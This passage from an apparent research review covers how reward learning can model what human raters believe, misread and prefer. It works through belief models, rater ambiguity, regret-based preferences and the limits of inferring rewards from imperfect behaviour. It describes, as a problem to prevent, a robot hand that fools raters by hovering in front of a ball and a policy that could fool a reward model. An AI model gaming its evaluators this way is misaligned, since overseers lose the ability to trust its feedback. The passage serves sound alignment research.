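The robot hand example needs only two features, "grasped" and "only in front". Suppose raters score a clip 1 if they believe they saw a grasp and 0 otherwise.

| Clip | Actual: grasped, only in front | Believed: grasped, only in front | Score |
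|---|---|---|---|
| Real grasp | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Hand in front of the ball, usual camera | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Hand in front of the ball, side camera | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

Suppose first that the learner has only the two clips from the usual camera. If it matches the scores to what actually happened, it gives both features a reward of 1, so the robot has no reason to grasp anything. If it matches the scores to what the raters believed, both clips are evidence that "grasped" is worth 1. The clips provide no evidence about "only in front", because the raters never believed they were seeing it. That feature could have any reward, even a higher one than grasping.

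The side camera resolves this because it lets raters see that the hand is not holding the ball, so their score of 0 shows that "only in front" is worth nothing. The learner can then use what was in the clip and what that is worth to correct the score of 1 that raters gave from the usual camera. A learner that ignored raters' beliefs would average the 1 and the 0 and value the same behaviour at 0.5.

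A belief model is *complete* if every set of feature rewards that fits the scores gives the same true returns. Lang and Forré prove that a model is complete if the actual feature strengths of every behaviour the system is capable of can be written as a weighted sum, with positive or negative weights, of the feature strengths that overseers believed the clips they judged had. So overseers must sometimes notice each kind of fault, but they don't have to notice it every time.

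This applies to ignorance as well as to hidden information. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer can read all of a program's code but misses a security flaw. Suppose they give this program a score of 3, and give −2 to an otherwise similar program in which they spot a flaw. Given what the reviewer noticed, a learner can infer that a flaw is worth −5 and lower the value of the first program from 3 to −2. If the reviewer never noticed a flaw in any program, their scores would fit even a reward function that favours flaws.

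Prior knowledge about the reward can make up for missing observations. Lang and Forré simplify the robot hand to a hand and a button on a grid of four squares, viewed from below. Pressing the square above or below the button can look the same as pressing the button. They assume that the overseer rewards only presses and does not care which way round the scene is. Pressing beside the button must then be worth the same as pressing above or below it, and the learner can work out that value from clips in which the hand is visibly to one side. Without this assumption, a reward function could add 1 for a press in one position and subtract 1 for a press in its mirror image, and the changes would cancel out in the feedback because the two presses look identical to the overseer.

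### Covering models

A developer usually won't even have a list of the features that an overseer has in mind. Lang and Forré prove that the learner can use different features, as long as its belief model *covers* the true one. A model covers the true one if, for every reward function the true model allows, it has one that produces the same true returns and the same scores.

For example, the overseer might think in terms of a grasp while the learner uses measurements of how firmly the thumb and the fingers press on the ball. If "grasped" is the average of the two measurements, a reward of 1 for grasping is the same as a reward of 0.5 for each measurement. The learner's model of the overseer's beliefs must also use these measurements, so when the overseer believes the hand has grasped the ball, the model must give the values a real grasp would produce, even if the hand is not touching the ball.

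If a covering model is also complete, any reward that fits the scores in that model gives the correct returns. Adding features and possible rewards makes a model more likely to cover the true one but can make it less likely to be complete, because a covering model is at least as ambiguous as the true model and can be more ambiguous. A model broad enough to allow for anything the overseer might believe may therefore leave the reward undetermined.

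### Building a belief model from a language model

Lang and Forré propose using the internal features of a large pretrained model, such as a language model, as the learner's features. Researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to simple weighted sums of a model's internal activations, which is the kind of relationship that covering requires. The proposal has three steps:

1. Give a version of the model the same observation that the overseer had, and record its internal features. These stand for what the overseer believes.
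2. Fit a reward to each feature so that the weighted sum predicts the overseer's feedback.
3. Give the full model the complete behaviour, and apply the same rewards to its internal features.

The result depends on whether the model in step 1 makes the same mistakes as the overseer. When the only problem is missing information, the same model can be used in both steps. It should mistake the hand in front of the ball for a grasp when it is given only the camera image, but not when it is given the full simulator data. The procedure is then almost the same as ordinary RLHF, except that during training the reward model is given only what the overseer saw. It must be given the complete behaviour when it scores the policy, or the policy could fool it in the same way as the raters.

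An overseer's ignorance is harder to imitate, because a capable model may recognise a flaw in code that the overseer can read but does not understand. Lang and Forré suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal. A prompt might change the model's answers without changing its internal features. Researchers have sometimes detected from a model's activations that a statement is true even when the model's output contradicts it. An earlier version would have its own blind spots, which may differ from the overseer's.

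The theory also does not fully cover comparisons, the usual form of feedback, which reveal scores only up to an added constant. That constant is harmless if the feature strengths always add up to the same total, but the activations of a pretrained model generally do not. Lang and Forré leave the question of how much this matters to experiments.

The paper proves its results about ambiguity, completeness and covering mathematically. It conjectures, but does not test, that a pretrained model can supply a covering and complete belief model. Its suggestions for future work include experiments with simulated overseers whose beliefs are known, so that researchers could compute the ambiguity in advance and check the predictions.

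### Changing what people see

A belief model can also help to prevent a false belief. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, tested this with people who were steering and navigating rather than rating an AI system. An automated assistant estimates the true situation and predicts what the person would believe after seeing each possible display. It then chooses the display that brings the two closest together:

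display shown = the one that minimises KL(assistant's beliefs ‖ person's predicted beliefs)

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are identical. To learn how someone forms beliefs, the researchers asked the person after each attempt what they had been trying to do. The researchers then searched for a model of perception under which the person's actions made sense.

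Twelve people took part in four tasks. In two, the researchers created a limitation and told the assistant about it. When the video in a driving game kept freezing, the assistant filled the gaps with predicted images of the current scene, and people drove much better (p < 0.001). When people had to recognise a handwritten digit as it appeared one row at a time, the assistant showed the most informative rows first. Average accuracy was 74.2 per cent, compared with 71.7 per cent with the rows in random order.

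In the other two tasks, the assistant had to learn the limitation from people's behaviour. In one, people had to reach a goal on a grid without seeing their own position, using the assistant's messages about nearby objects. Their maps left out some of the objects, so messages about those were useless. An assistant that assumed everyone had a complete map kept mentioning the missing objects. The learning assistant worked out which objects people ignored and mentioned others instead. With its help, people reached the goal faster than they did without help (p < 0.01), and made better progress than with the assistant that assumed a complete map. This is direct evidence that a fitted belief model can be more useful than assuming people understand everything they are shown. The case was simple, though, because the model had only one unknown number. Even then, the researchers had to pool data from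 several participants to estimate it.

The last task was a version of Lunar Lander in which people had to keep the spacecraft level. From their mistakes, the assistant inferred that they underestimated its tilt, so it exaggerated the tilt indicator. The craft then stayed more level (p < 0.05), and participants reported that it was easier to tell when it was tilted. But the exaggeration might also help someone who sees the tilt correctly but reacts too slowly. Practice could have contributed to the results in both of these tasks, because the learning assistant needed data from earlier attempts and so was always tested last. Reddy and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain much, since performance improved sharply as soon as the assistance began.

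The same method could in principle choose camera angles or summaries for raters. But a mistaken model of their perception would do harm, because an exaggerated indicator misleads anyone who was reading the original correctly. The assistant also has to know the true situation better than the rater does. That is realistic for a simulated robot hand, because the developer has access to its exact position, but much less realistic for a proof that nobody involved can check.

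## Modelling how the overseer reads the question

An overseer who has seen and understood everything a system did may still give a misleading label because the question has more than one reading. Suppose a developer asks which of two car journeys was better. One car overtook on a blind bend and happened to arrive early. The other waited and arrived on time. Overseers who judge the result will choose the first car, and those who judge the driving will choose the second. If the developer wanted to know about the driving, overseers who went by arrival time misread the question. The learner can also misinterpret the labels, by treating judgments of the driving as judgments of arrival time.

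A general model allows for several readings. Let s_q(A) be A's score under reading q, and P(q) the share of overseers who use that reading:

P(A preferred to B) = Σ P(q) × σ(s_q(A) − s_q(B)), summed over the readings q

Standard reward learning assumes that there is only one reading.

### Instructions that mix several questions

Coyne argues that a question's wording should depend on which of three roles the rater has: extending the designers' judgement, providing evidence or exercising authority. "Which best fits company policy?" asks raters to extend the designers' judgement. A question about what most people would find offensive asks them for evidence about the community. A question about whether the system should be able to produce an answer at all asks them to use their own authority to decide.

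One rater could answer these questions differently without contradicting themselves. Suppose a chatbot quotes a swear word from a song. The rater may know that company policy allows it, expect most people to object, and personally think the chatbot should be free to quote lyrics. If the rater is asked only "Is this answer acceptable?", they have to guess which question the developer means.

Coyne calls the resulting mixture fragmentation and gives the example of InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model whose instructions for raters said to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Fragmentation may partly explain why raters often disagree, but the evidence comes from reading published instructions. Coyne calls for experiments on how much instructions change raters' answers.

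The recommended remedy is a separate process for each quality. Raters with medical knowledge might check dosages, for example, while the company sets the tone. The developer must still decide how much each quality counts.

### Answers without a settled preference

Even a clear question may ask for a preference that the rater doesn't have. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, an earlier version of their paper on genuine preferences, distinguish such preferences from three other sources of answers:

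- *Non-attitudes*: the rater has no opinion but answers because the task requires it.
- *Constructed preferences*: the rater forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out.
- *Measurement artefacts*: the answer reflects a fault in the task or a misunderstanding of it.

Asking the same question twice can reveal non-attitudes, and rewording it without changing its meaning can reveal constructed preferences. Neither test will detect a consistent misreading of the criterion. To find such a misreading, developers could interview raters about how they interpret the criterion, or look for groups of raters who differ consistently on particular items.

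The researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 1 to 100, in which the same person gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 cases to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, 4 to artefacts and 1 to a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

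These proportions do not measure how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the cases for their inconsistency. They also used the content of each exchange to assign a cause, since a changed score alone is not enough to identify one.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 16.7 per cent of people's ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale, though this figure comes from only three pairs of prompts. One person gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and zero to a similar request worded differently.

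If a rater has no preference, β should be zero, which means the learner ignores the label. A constructed preference may carry some information, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend improving the question and interpreting the answers cautiously. They leave open whether filtering labels in this way produces a better reward model.

### Ratings and rankings

The format of a question can also change how people answer it. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings of single answers on a seven-point scale and, separately, choices between pairs of the same answers. The preference implied by the two ratings disagreed with the direct choice in 59 per cent of 500 pairs.

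Most of these disagreements involved a tie in one format:

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict, including ties in both formats | 40.6% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% |

A coarse scale is likely to produce ties. Two answers worth 5.6 and 6.4 would both round to 6, although a rater who saw them together might clearly prefer the second. When both formats showed a preference, the preferences conflicted about a third of the time.

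Ordinary disagreement between raters may explain much of the rest. Bansal and colleagues found that one rater's choices agreed with the majority of three others 62.7 per cent of the time, with half credit given when only one side recorded a tie. Scored the same way, ratings and direct choices agree 63 per cent of the time. Changing the format therefore seems to alter the verdict about as much as changing the rater.

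People's evaluations of the trained systems give better evidence that format matters. The researchers used AI-generated feedback to train one reward model on ratings and another on choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by direct choice, the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people gave ratings instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and 5 for the one trained on ratings. A developer who evaluates a system in the format used for training may therefore overestimate how much it has improved.

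### Options the person never considered

The learner can misread a sensible choice if it is wrong about which alternatives the person noticed. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy pack of peanuts without noticing a larger, cheaper pack in dull packaging. A learner that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

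The Boltzmann likelihood depends explicitly on the set C of options that the person considered:

P(choice | reward, C) = exp(β × reward of choice) / Σ exp(β × reward of option), summed over the options in C

Suppose the flashy pack is truly worth 1 to the shopper, the plain pack 3 and buying nothing 0. The learner compares this with a false reward that swaps the values of the two packs. With β = 1, the purchase has these probabilities:

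| Options in the learner's model | Under the true reward | Under the false reward | Odds for the false reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashy pack or nothing | 73% | 95% | 1.3 to 1 |
| Both packs or nothing | 11% | 84% | 7.4 to 1 |

Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated routes across a grid containing a goal and patches of lava. They measured how much reward a robot lost when it assumed the wrong set of options for the person rather than the right one. The median loss was zero for each kind of mismatch they tested.

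The mean loss depended on what the learner got wrong. If the person had considered the best option, the mean loss was 0.04 when the learner assumed too few options and -0.04, a slight gain, when it assumed too many. If the person had overlooked the best option but the learner's list included it, along with everything the person considered, the mean loss was 0.23. It rose to 2.06, with a maximum of 24.7, when the learner's list also left out some options that the person had considered. The person's choice could then be the worst on the learner's list, which led the learner to infer roughly the opposite of the true reward.

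Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a large set of options. This would make the worst errors rarer, but it wouldn't help in the peanut example, where the learner's set is already too large. Direct comparisons largely avoid the problem because the developer knows which two options were on the screen. The problem remains for demonstrations, since only the demonstrator knows which alternatives they considered.

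### Outcomes or decisions

Even when both options are on the screen, people may judge them by something other than the reward earned. Christiano and colleagues' method assumes that people compare the total reward within each clip, called its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret instead, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible decisions:

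- partial return: P(A preferred to B) = σ(return of A − return of B)
- regret: P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret of B − regret of A)

In a task without chance events, the regret of a clip is V(start) − (return + V(end)), where V is the highest total reward obtainable from a situation onward.

For example, a robot is five steps from its goal, and each step has a reward of −1. In clip A it takes two steps towards the goal, and in clip B it takes two steps away. Both clips have a return of −2, so the first model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. Clip A has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and clip B has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the second model predicts that people will choose A 98 per cent of the time.

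Knox and colleagues taught 50 people the rewards in a delivery game and collected 1,812 preferences between clips. The partial return model typically assigned a probability of 54 per cent to the answers people gave (average log loss 0.62), and the regret model 57 per cent (0.57), compared with 50 per cent for guessing (0.69). Regret fitted better but left most of the variation unexplained.

Assuming partial return hurt performance most when data were scarce. With roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the partial-return model. With about 180 or more, both models always did. However, the researchers had collected some of the comparisons to help the partial-return model. Without them, that model led to behaviour worse than random.

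One reason is that comparisons based on partial return cannot reveal a constant added to the reward of every step, because it cancels out between clips of equal length. But if the constant turns a penalty of 1 per step into a reward of 1, the robot will do best by never reaching its goal. Comparisons based on regret do not have this ambiguity, and Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of them determines which policies are best. The regret model does assume that people can recognise good decisions, so it suits tasks they understand.

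*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers a learner that assumes people judge by partial return when they actually judge by regret. The learner then mistakes a measure of each decision's quality for the reward. In the robot example, it would score a step towards the goal as 0 and a step away as −2, instead of −1 for both. A robot following these scores reaches the goal on the original map, but if a new wall blocks the way, the scores still favour the old route.

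The distinction matters less for most current feedback on language models, which usually concerns a single answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) write in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that the two preference models largely coincide in that case, and they expect the distinction to matter more for longer tasks with many decisions.

### Doing a task or teaching it

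People who know that a system is learning from them may act differently from people who just want to complete the task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare two models of a demonstration:

- literal: P(demonstration | reward) ∝ exp(reward of the demonstration)
- teaching: P(demonstration | reward) ∝ the probability that a literal learner would give this reward after seeing the demonstration

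Suppose a learner sees someone take the pavement around a lawn, and starts out thinking that walking on the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. If it were allowed, a literal person would use either route half the time. A learner that assumes the person is literal therefore concludes that walking on the grass is forbidden with probability 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 67 per cent. If the learner instead assumes the person is teaching, it becomes certain that walking on the grass is forbidden, because a teacher would always cross the grass to show that it was allowed.

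The learner that takes the person literally is still right if the person was teaching, though less confident than it could be. But the learner that assumes teaching will be certain that the grass is forbidden even if the person was literal and the grass is allowed.

Milli and Dragan prove that, if the person and the learner share the same goal, a literal learner paired with a teacher does at least as well as a learner that wrongly assumes a literal person is teaching. By definition, a teacher's behaviour helps a literal learner at least as much as a literal person's does. The literal learner is designed for literal people, so no other learner does better with them.

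The two learners were tested on demonstrations from 60 people playing a game in which each of three tile colours could be safe or carry a penalty. Some participants knew that another person would learn from their moves and that they would earn a bonus based on that person's score. Even for these participants, the learner that assumed they were teaching was no more accurate than the literal one.

Part of the reason may be that the literal model fitted 30 per cent of the would-be teachers better. In simulation, this mixture reduced the accuracy of the learner that assumed people were teaching. Its accuracy fell to 90 per cent, which was still better than the literal learner's, so people must also have departed from the teaching model in other ways. A model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour predicted people's moves much better but did not infer the reward more accurately. Milli and Dragan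 show with a small example that a model can be better at predicting behaviour and still be worse at identifying the reward behind it.

Raters may also use their answers to teach the system. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which annotators changed their answers when they believed the answers would train a system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to instil a norm.

### Several criteria in one reward

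A developer who pools the labels mixes different readings of the question. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk observe that the available datasets typically contain only prompts, candidate answers and recorded preferences. The criterion behind each choice is therefore hidden context, which Siththaranjan and colleagues model by making the reward depend on both the answer and an unrecorded variable.

Suppose a user makes a dangerous request, and overseers are asked which answer is more helpful in 60 per cent of comparisons and which is less harmful in the other 40 per cent. A full answer beats a refusal by 3 points on helpfulness and loses by 10 on harmlessness. It wins 0.6 × σ(3) + 0.4 × σ(−10) = 57 per cent of comparisons, so a learner that pools them gives the full answer a reward 0.29 higher than the refusal's. A weighted average of the two gaps would put the refusal ahead by 2.2. Making the full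 answer ten times as harmful would barely change the learned reward, because it already loses nearly every comparison on harmlessness.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that pooling can give raters a reason to misreport their preferences in order to influence the result.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible scores for each answer. The range tends to be wide when the criteria conflict. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the method detected the conflict without being told which criterion applied to each label. Ranking answers by the lower part of their range made the reward model much less likely to prefer answers that comply with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a system's safeguards.

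Honest disagreement about values could also produce a wide range, so the developer cannot infer the cause from the range alone. If the developer knows which question each rater answered, it is simpler to record the question and fit a separate reward to each criterion.

### Changing the question or changing the model

A developer can try to make people answer in line with the model's assumptions, instead of modelling how they already answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in grid games. In one experiment, they taught people to calculate partial return or regret before comparing clips. In another, they changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage judgements of partial return, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes". To encourage judgements of regret, they asked which path reflected "better decision-making".

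The table compares each method with a control group. The last column shows whether the learner reached near-optimal behaviour more often when it assumed the intended model.

| Method | Intended model | Did answers move towards it? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, same game | Partial return | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, it got worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
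| Training, then a new game | Partial return | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| New question | Regret | No significant change | Yes |

Training changed people's answers more reliably than rewording the question did, but people who had learned to calculate regret didn't apply this to a new game. The researchers suspect fatigue, since these participants reported more difficulty concentrating. Rewording also had an unintended effect in a version of the game with random events, where a question meant to encourage a different way of judging moved answers significantly towards regret.

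These results are tentative. Each group had only nine or ten people, and the significance tests compared individual answers, although answers from the same person are not independent. The researchers judged the improvement in the learned reward from graphs, without a statistical test. Changes in the reward also did not consistently match changes in people's answers. The reward got worse in one case where the answers had moved as intended, and improved in two where they had not moved significantly.

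In this setting, changing the model seems to work better than training people to fit the usual one, partial return. In the new game, untrained people's answers fitted the regret model better than trained people's answers fitted partial return. The experiment measured this advantage in the fit to people's answers, not in the learned reward.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest asking both questions and using each set of answers with its own model. In the case of lottery tickets, judgements of outcomes would show that winning is better than losing, and judgements of decisions would show that buying a ticket is a mistake.

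## Learning the error model, and the cost of getting it wrong

All the error models so far start from a developer's idea of how people go wrong. It would be simpler to fit the reward and the error model together to a large record of what people do, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this works only if the learner also assumes something it could not learn from observation.

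### Any behaviour fits any reward

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes the person's skill, biases and false beliefs, so it serves as an error model. The learner observes the person's policy π and looks for a pair (p, R) that would produce it, so that p(R) = π.

They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner produces π from R. For the proof, let p be the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. Then p(R) = π for any R.

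Suppose a rater chooses the polished but wrong answer B over the correct but plain answer A 73 per cent of the time. These choices fit a reward that puts B ahead by 1. They fit a reward that puts A ahead by 100 just as well, if the rater's error model is "choose B 73 per cent of the time, whatever the rewards are". More labels would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the learner knows the rater's policy perfectly.

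Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Doubling every reward doesn't change how policies rank, and a learner can resolve some others by watching an optimal planner in many environments. This may not work when the planner is unknown, because it could err differently in each environment. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the learner does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the learner's regret at least half of the worst possible. Every reward function fits the behaviour, so watching the person doesn't improve the regret bound the learner can guarantee.

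### Why the simplest explanation can be absurd

Armstrong and Mindermann find that a preference for simple explanations favours contrived pairs of planner and reward, such as those whose planner ignores all rewards. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Applying the planner to the reward always gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three degenerate pairs come very close to that limit. The last column applies them to a rater who always chooses B.

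| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and picks B by reflex |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants to pick B and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants to avoid B and always fails |

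Each pair needs only the program for the policy and a few more lines. A realistic pair needs much more, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and where it applies. In anchoring, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People in different cultures also disagree about what counts as irrational, and individuals sometimes change their minds about it, so a realistic pair includes choices that behaviour does not determine. This part of the argument is qualitative, and the paper presents its conclusion as a conjecture.

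Simplicity also cannot distinguish the true pair from the reversed pair, in which both the planner and the reward are negated. Let the reversed planner −p be defined by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the reversed pair fits the behaviour exactly, and the two minus signs make the program barely longer. The reversed pair describes someone who wants the opposite of what the real person wants and is as bad at getting it as the real person is good at getting what they want.

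Armstrong and Mindermann consider several fixes. Penalising slow programs does not remove the first degenerate pair, which takes no longer to run than the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because each degenerate pair has one trivially simple part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but would allow hybrids that use one degenerate pair in some situations and another elsewhere. Because program length depends on the programming language, someone could design a language in which the true pair is the shortest, but they would have to know the true pair first.

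The learner needs a *normative assumption*, which is an assumption about the reward or the planner that observations alone cannot supply. People constantly make such assumptions and mostly share them, so two onlookers will agree that a man who trips on the kerb did not want to fall. The methods in earlier sections also rely on them. Assuming a positive β rules out the mirror image, and so does Han and colleagues' requirement that each rater be more likely to approve an acceptable item than an unacceptable one.

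A learner can infer more if it assumes more about how the person errs. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a person who is still learning to act well. If the learner assumes only that the person's average loss from inexperience shrinks towards zero, it can in general identify the best action in each situation but not how the others compare. If it assumes Boltzmann choice, it can bound the error in its estimate of the whole reward function, and the bound depends on how often the person visited each situation.

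### Learning the planner from demonstrations

Suppose a student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. A learner that attributes the lateness to noise cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to be late. A learner that assumes the wrong bias, such as hyperbolic discounting, may conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to motivate learning the planner from data, with help from a normative assumption.

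They simulated 12 demonstrators moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One planned perfectly. Five had a bias: naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, myopia, or too much or too little confidence that a move would go as intended. The other six were noisy versions of these. The learner's planner was a neural network that took a map and a reward and returned a policy. The learner could fit the network to behaviour when the rewards were known, or hold the network fixed and search for the rewards that best explained the behaviour.

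The researchers tried two methods, each based on a different normative assumption. In the first, the learner was given the rewards behind 7,000 demonstrations, trained the network on those, and then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. This assumes that the person plans the same way in both sets. In the second, the learner was given none of the rewards, and the assumption was that the person was close to optimal. The learner first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and its estimates of the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations.

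The table gives the reward earned by planning perfectly for the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum.

| Learner's model of the demonstrator | Six without noise | Six with noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimality | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, learned from an optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
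| Network, learned from a random start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner, assumes optimality | 96% | 48% | 72% |

On average, both ways of learning the planner did better than either fixed assumption. The version with the random start illustrates the impossibility theorem. It had nothing to steer it towards sensible planners, and it recovered almost none of the reward. It still predicted 72 per cent of the perfect planner's moves on new maps, compared with 64 per cent for the version with the optimal start, so a developer who chose between them by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about the reward.

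The last row replaces the network with an exact planning algorithm. For the perfect planner, this recovered 98 per cent of the reward, against 87 per cent for the network learned from known rewards and 88.5 per cent for the one with the optimal start. (The paper's text gives 86.2 per cent for the second of these methods, but its table lists that figure under a variant that adjusts the network and the rewards in turn instead of together.)

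The exact planner also beat the learned networks on all five demonstrators who were biased but not noisy, although it did not account for their biases. In these grids, approximate planning did more harm than ignoring the bias. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality can work well here because a biased demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square still reveals where it is. Noise did far more damage, and the exact planner scored 9 per cent on a plain Boltzmann demonstrator. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for allowing for noise than for learning biases. Better networks would reduce the loss from approximate planning, but few people would provide thousands of demonstrations.

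### Evidence that separates the causes

Known rewards help because only the planner is left to infer. The equivalent for raters is an item with a known answer, where any wrong label must come from an error. But the label does not show what caused the error. The three faulty judges in the earlier example all make the same choices, even though different things would change their minds.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example of this. Alice has a full house, and only four tens would beat it. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. These two rewards are opposites, but her decision fits both. Watching her play when she knew Bob's cards would help to show which reward she has, since someone who knowingly calls against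 four tens is not after the money.

A developer can do the same with raters by changing one thing and asking them to judge again. The table shows how often each judge should then choose A. The last judge has made no error and sincerely cares only about polish.

| Judge | Nothing changed | Background knowledge supplied | Full answers shown | Question clarified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell which answer is correct | 27% | 73% | 27% | 27% |
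| Did not see the mistake in B | 27% | 27% | 73% | 27% |
| Took the question to be about style | 27% | 27% | 27% | 73% |
| Cares only about polish | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% |

Each change has to be narrow enough for us to tell the judges apart. A note saying "B contains a mistake" is too broad because it would correct both of the first two judges. A reference work on the subject would let the first judge recognise the mistake, but it would not help the second, whose screen does not show it.

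These repeated judgements can also measure how common each fault is. Suppose 30 per cent of raters are sound, 30 per cent lack the knowledge, 25 per cent do not see the mistake and 15 per cent misread the question, and A wins 41 per cent of the comparisons. If correcting a fault raises A's share by 46 points among the raters who have it, correcting each fault separately raises the overall share to 55, 52 and 48 per cent. Dividing each rise by 46 points recovers the 30, 25 and 15 per cent. The smallest rise, 7 points, is about equal to the margin of error with 400 judgements under each condition. Having the same raters judge twice would need fewer judgements, but some people change their answer just because they are asked again. Having part of the group repeat the task with nothing changed would measure how often this happens.

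Raters with two faults are harder to find. Someone who cannot tell which answer is correct and also thinks the question is about style will not respond to a change that addresses only one of these faults. Finding such raters requires testing changes in combination, and three changes that can each be present or absent make eight versions of the task.

Two assumptions remain. The first is that errors on the test items resemble errors elsewhere, as Shah and colleagues assume for planners in similar environments. This is doubtful for errors caused by ignorance, because developers mostly have answer keys for questions that somebody can already check. The second is that raters judge better when they have more knowledge, a fuller view or a clearer question. The data would fit equally well if the rater's first answer had been right and the extra material had confused them. Armstrong and Mindermann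 acknowledge that judging Alice by her other behaviour in their poker example already involves many normative assumptions. The second assumption here is also normative, but most people would accept it as long as the reference material is accurate and short enough to read.

### When a nearly correct model is enough

Even a carefully tested error model will be wrong in its details. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how wrong the learned reward can be when the model is only slightly wrong. Misspecification may be manageable if the resulting error in the reward is also small, but it may be insurmountable in practice if that error can be large.

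In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove a negative and a positive result. The negative result applies to any task with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any dataset, there could be a person whose behaviour differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

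In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown parameter determines whether low or high numbers earn more reward. The true parameter is near 0, so low numbers earn more, but the person overvalues a tiny interval next to 1. If the interval is a trillionth wide and the person favours it by a factor of a billion, they will pick a number from it less than once in a thousand choices, so the learner's model of the person is almost right. But if the learner observes only one choice, and that choice falls in the interval, it infers a parameter near 1. The proof places the person's error exactly on the observed actions, and Hong and colleagues consider this coincidence unlikely in practice.

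Their good result requires the models to be strongly log-concave. This means that, as the reward parameter varies, the logarithm of the probability of any given action forms a single hump with a curvature of at least c everywhere. Then:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × KL(person's choices ‖ model's predictions)

The divergence is an average over the situations that the person visits, with the model's predictions computed for the true reward.

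With unlimited data, maximum likelihood finds the reward whose predictions diverge least from the person's choices. By log-concavity, the divergence at any other reward is larger by at least c/2 times the squared distance from this inferred reward. The divergence at the true reward is therefore at least c/2 times the squared error, which gives the bound that the squared error is at most 2/c times the divergence there.

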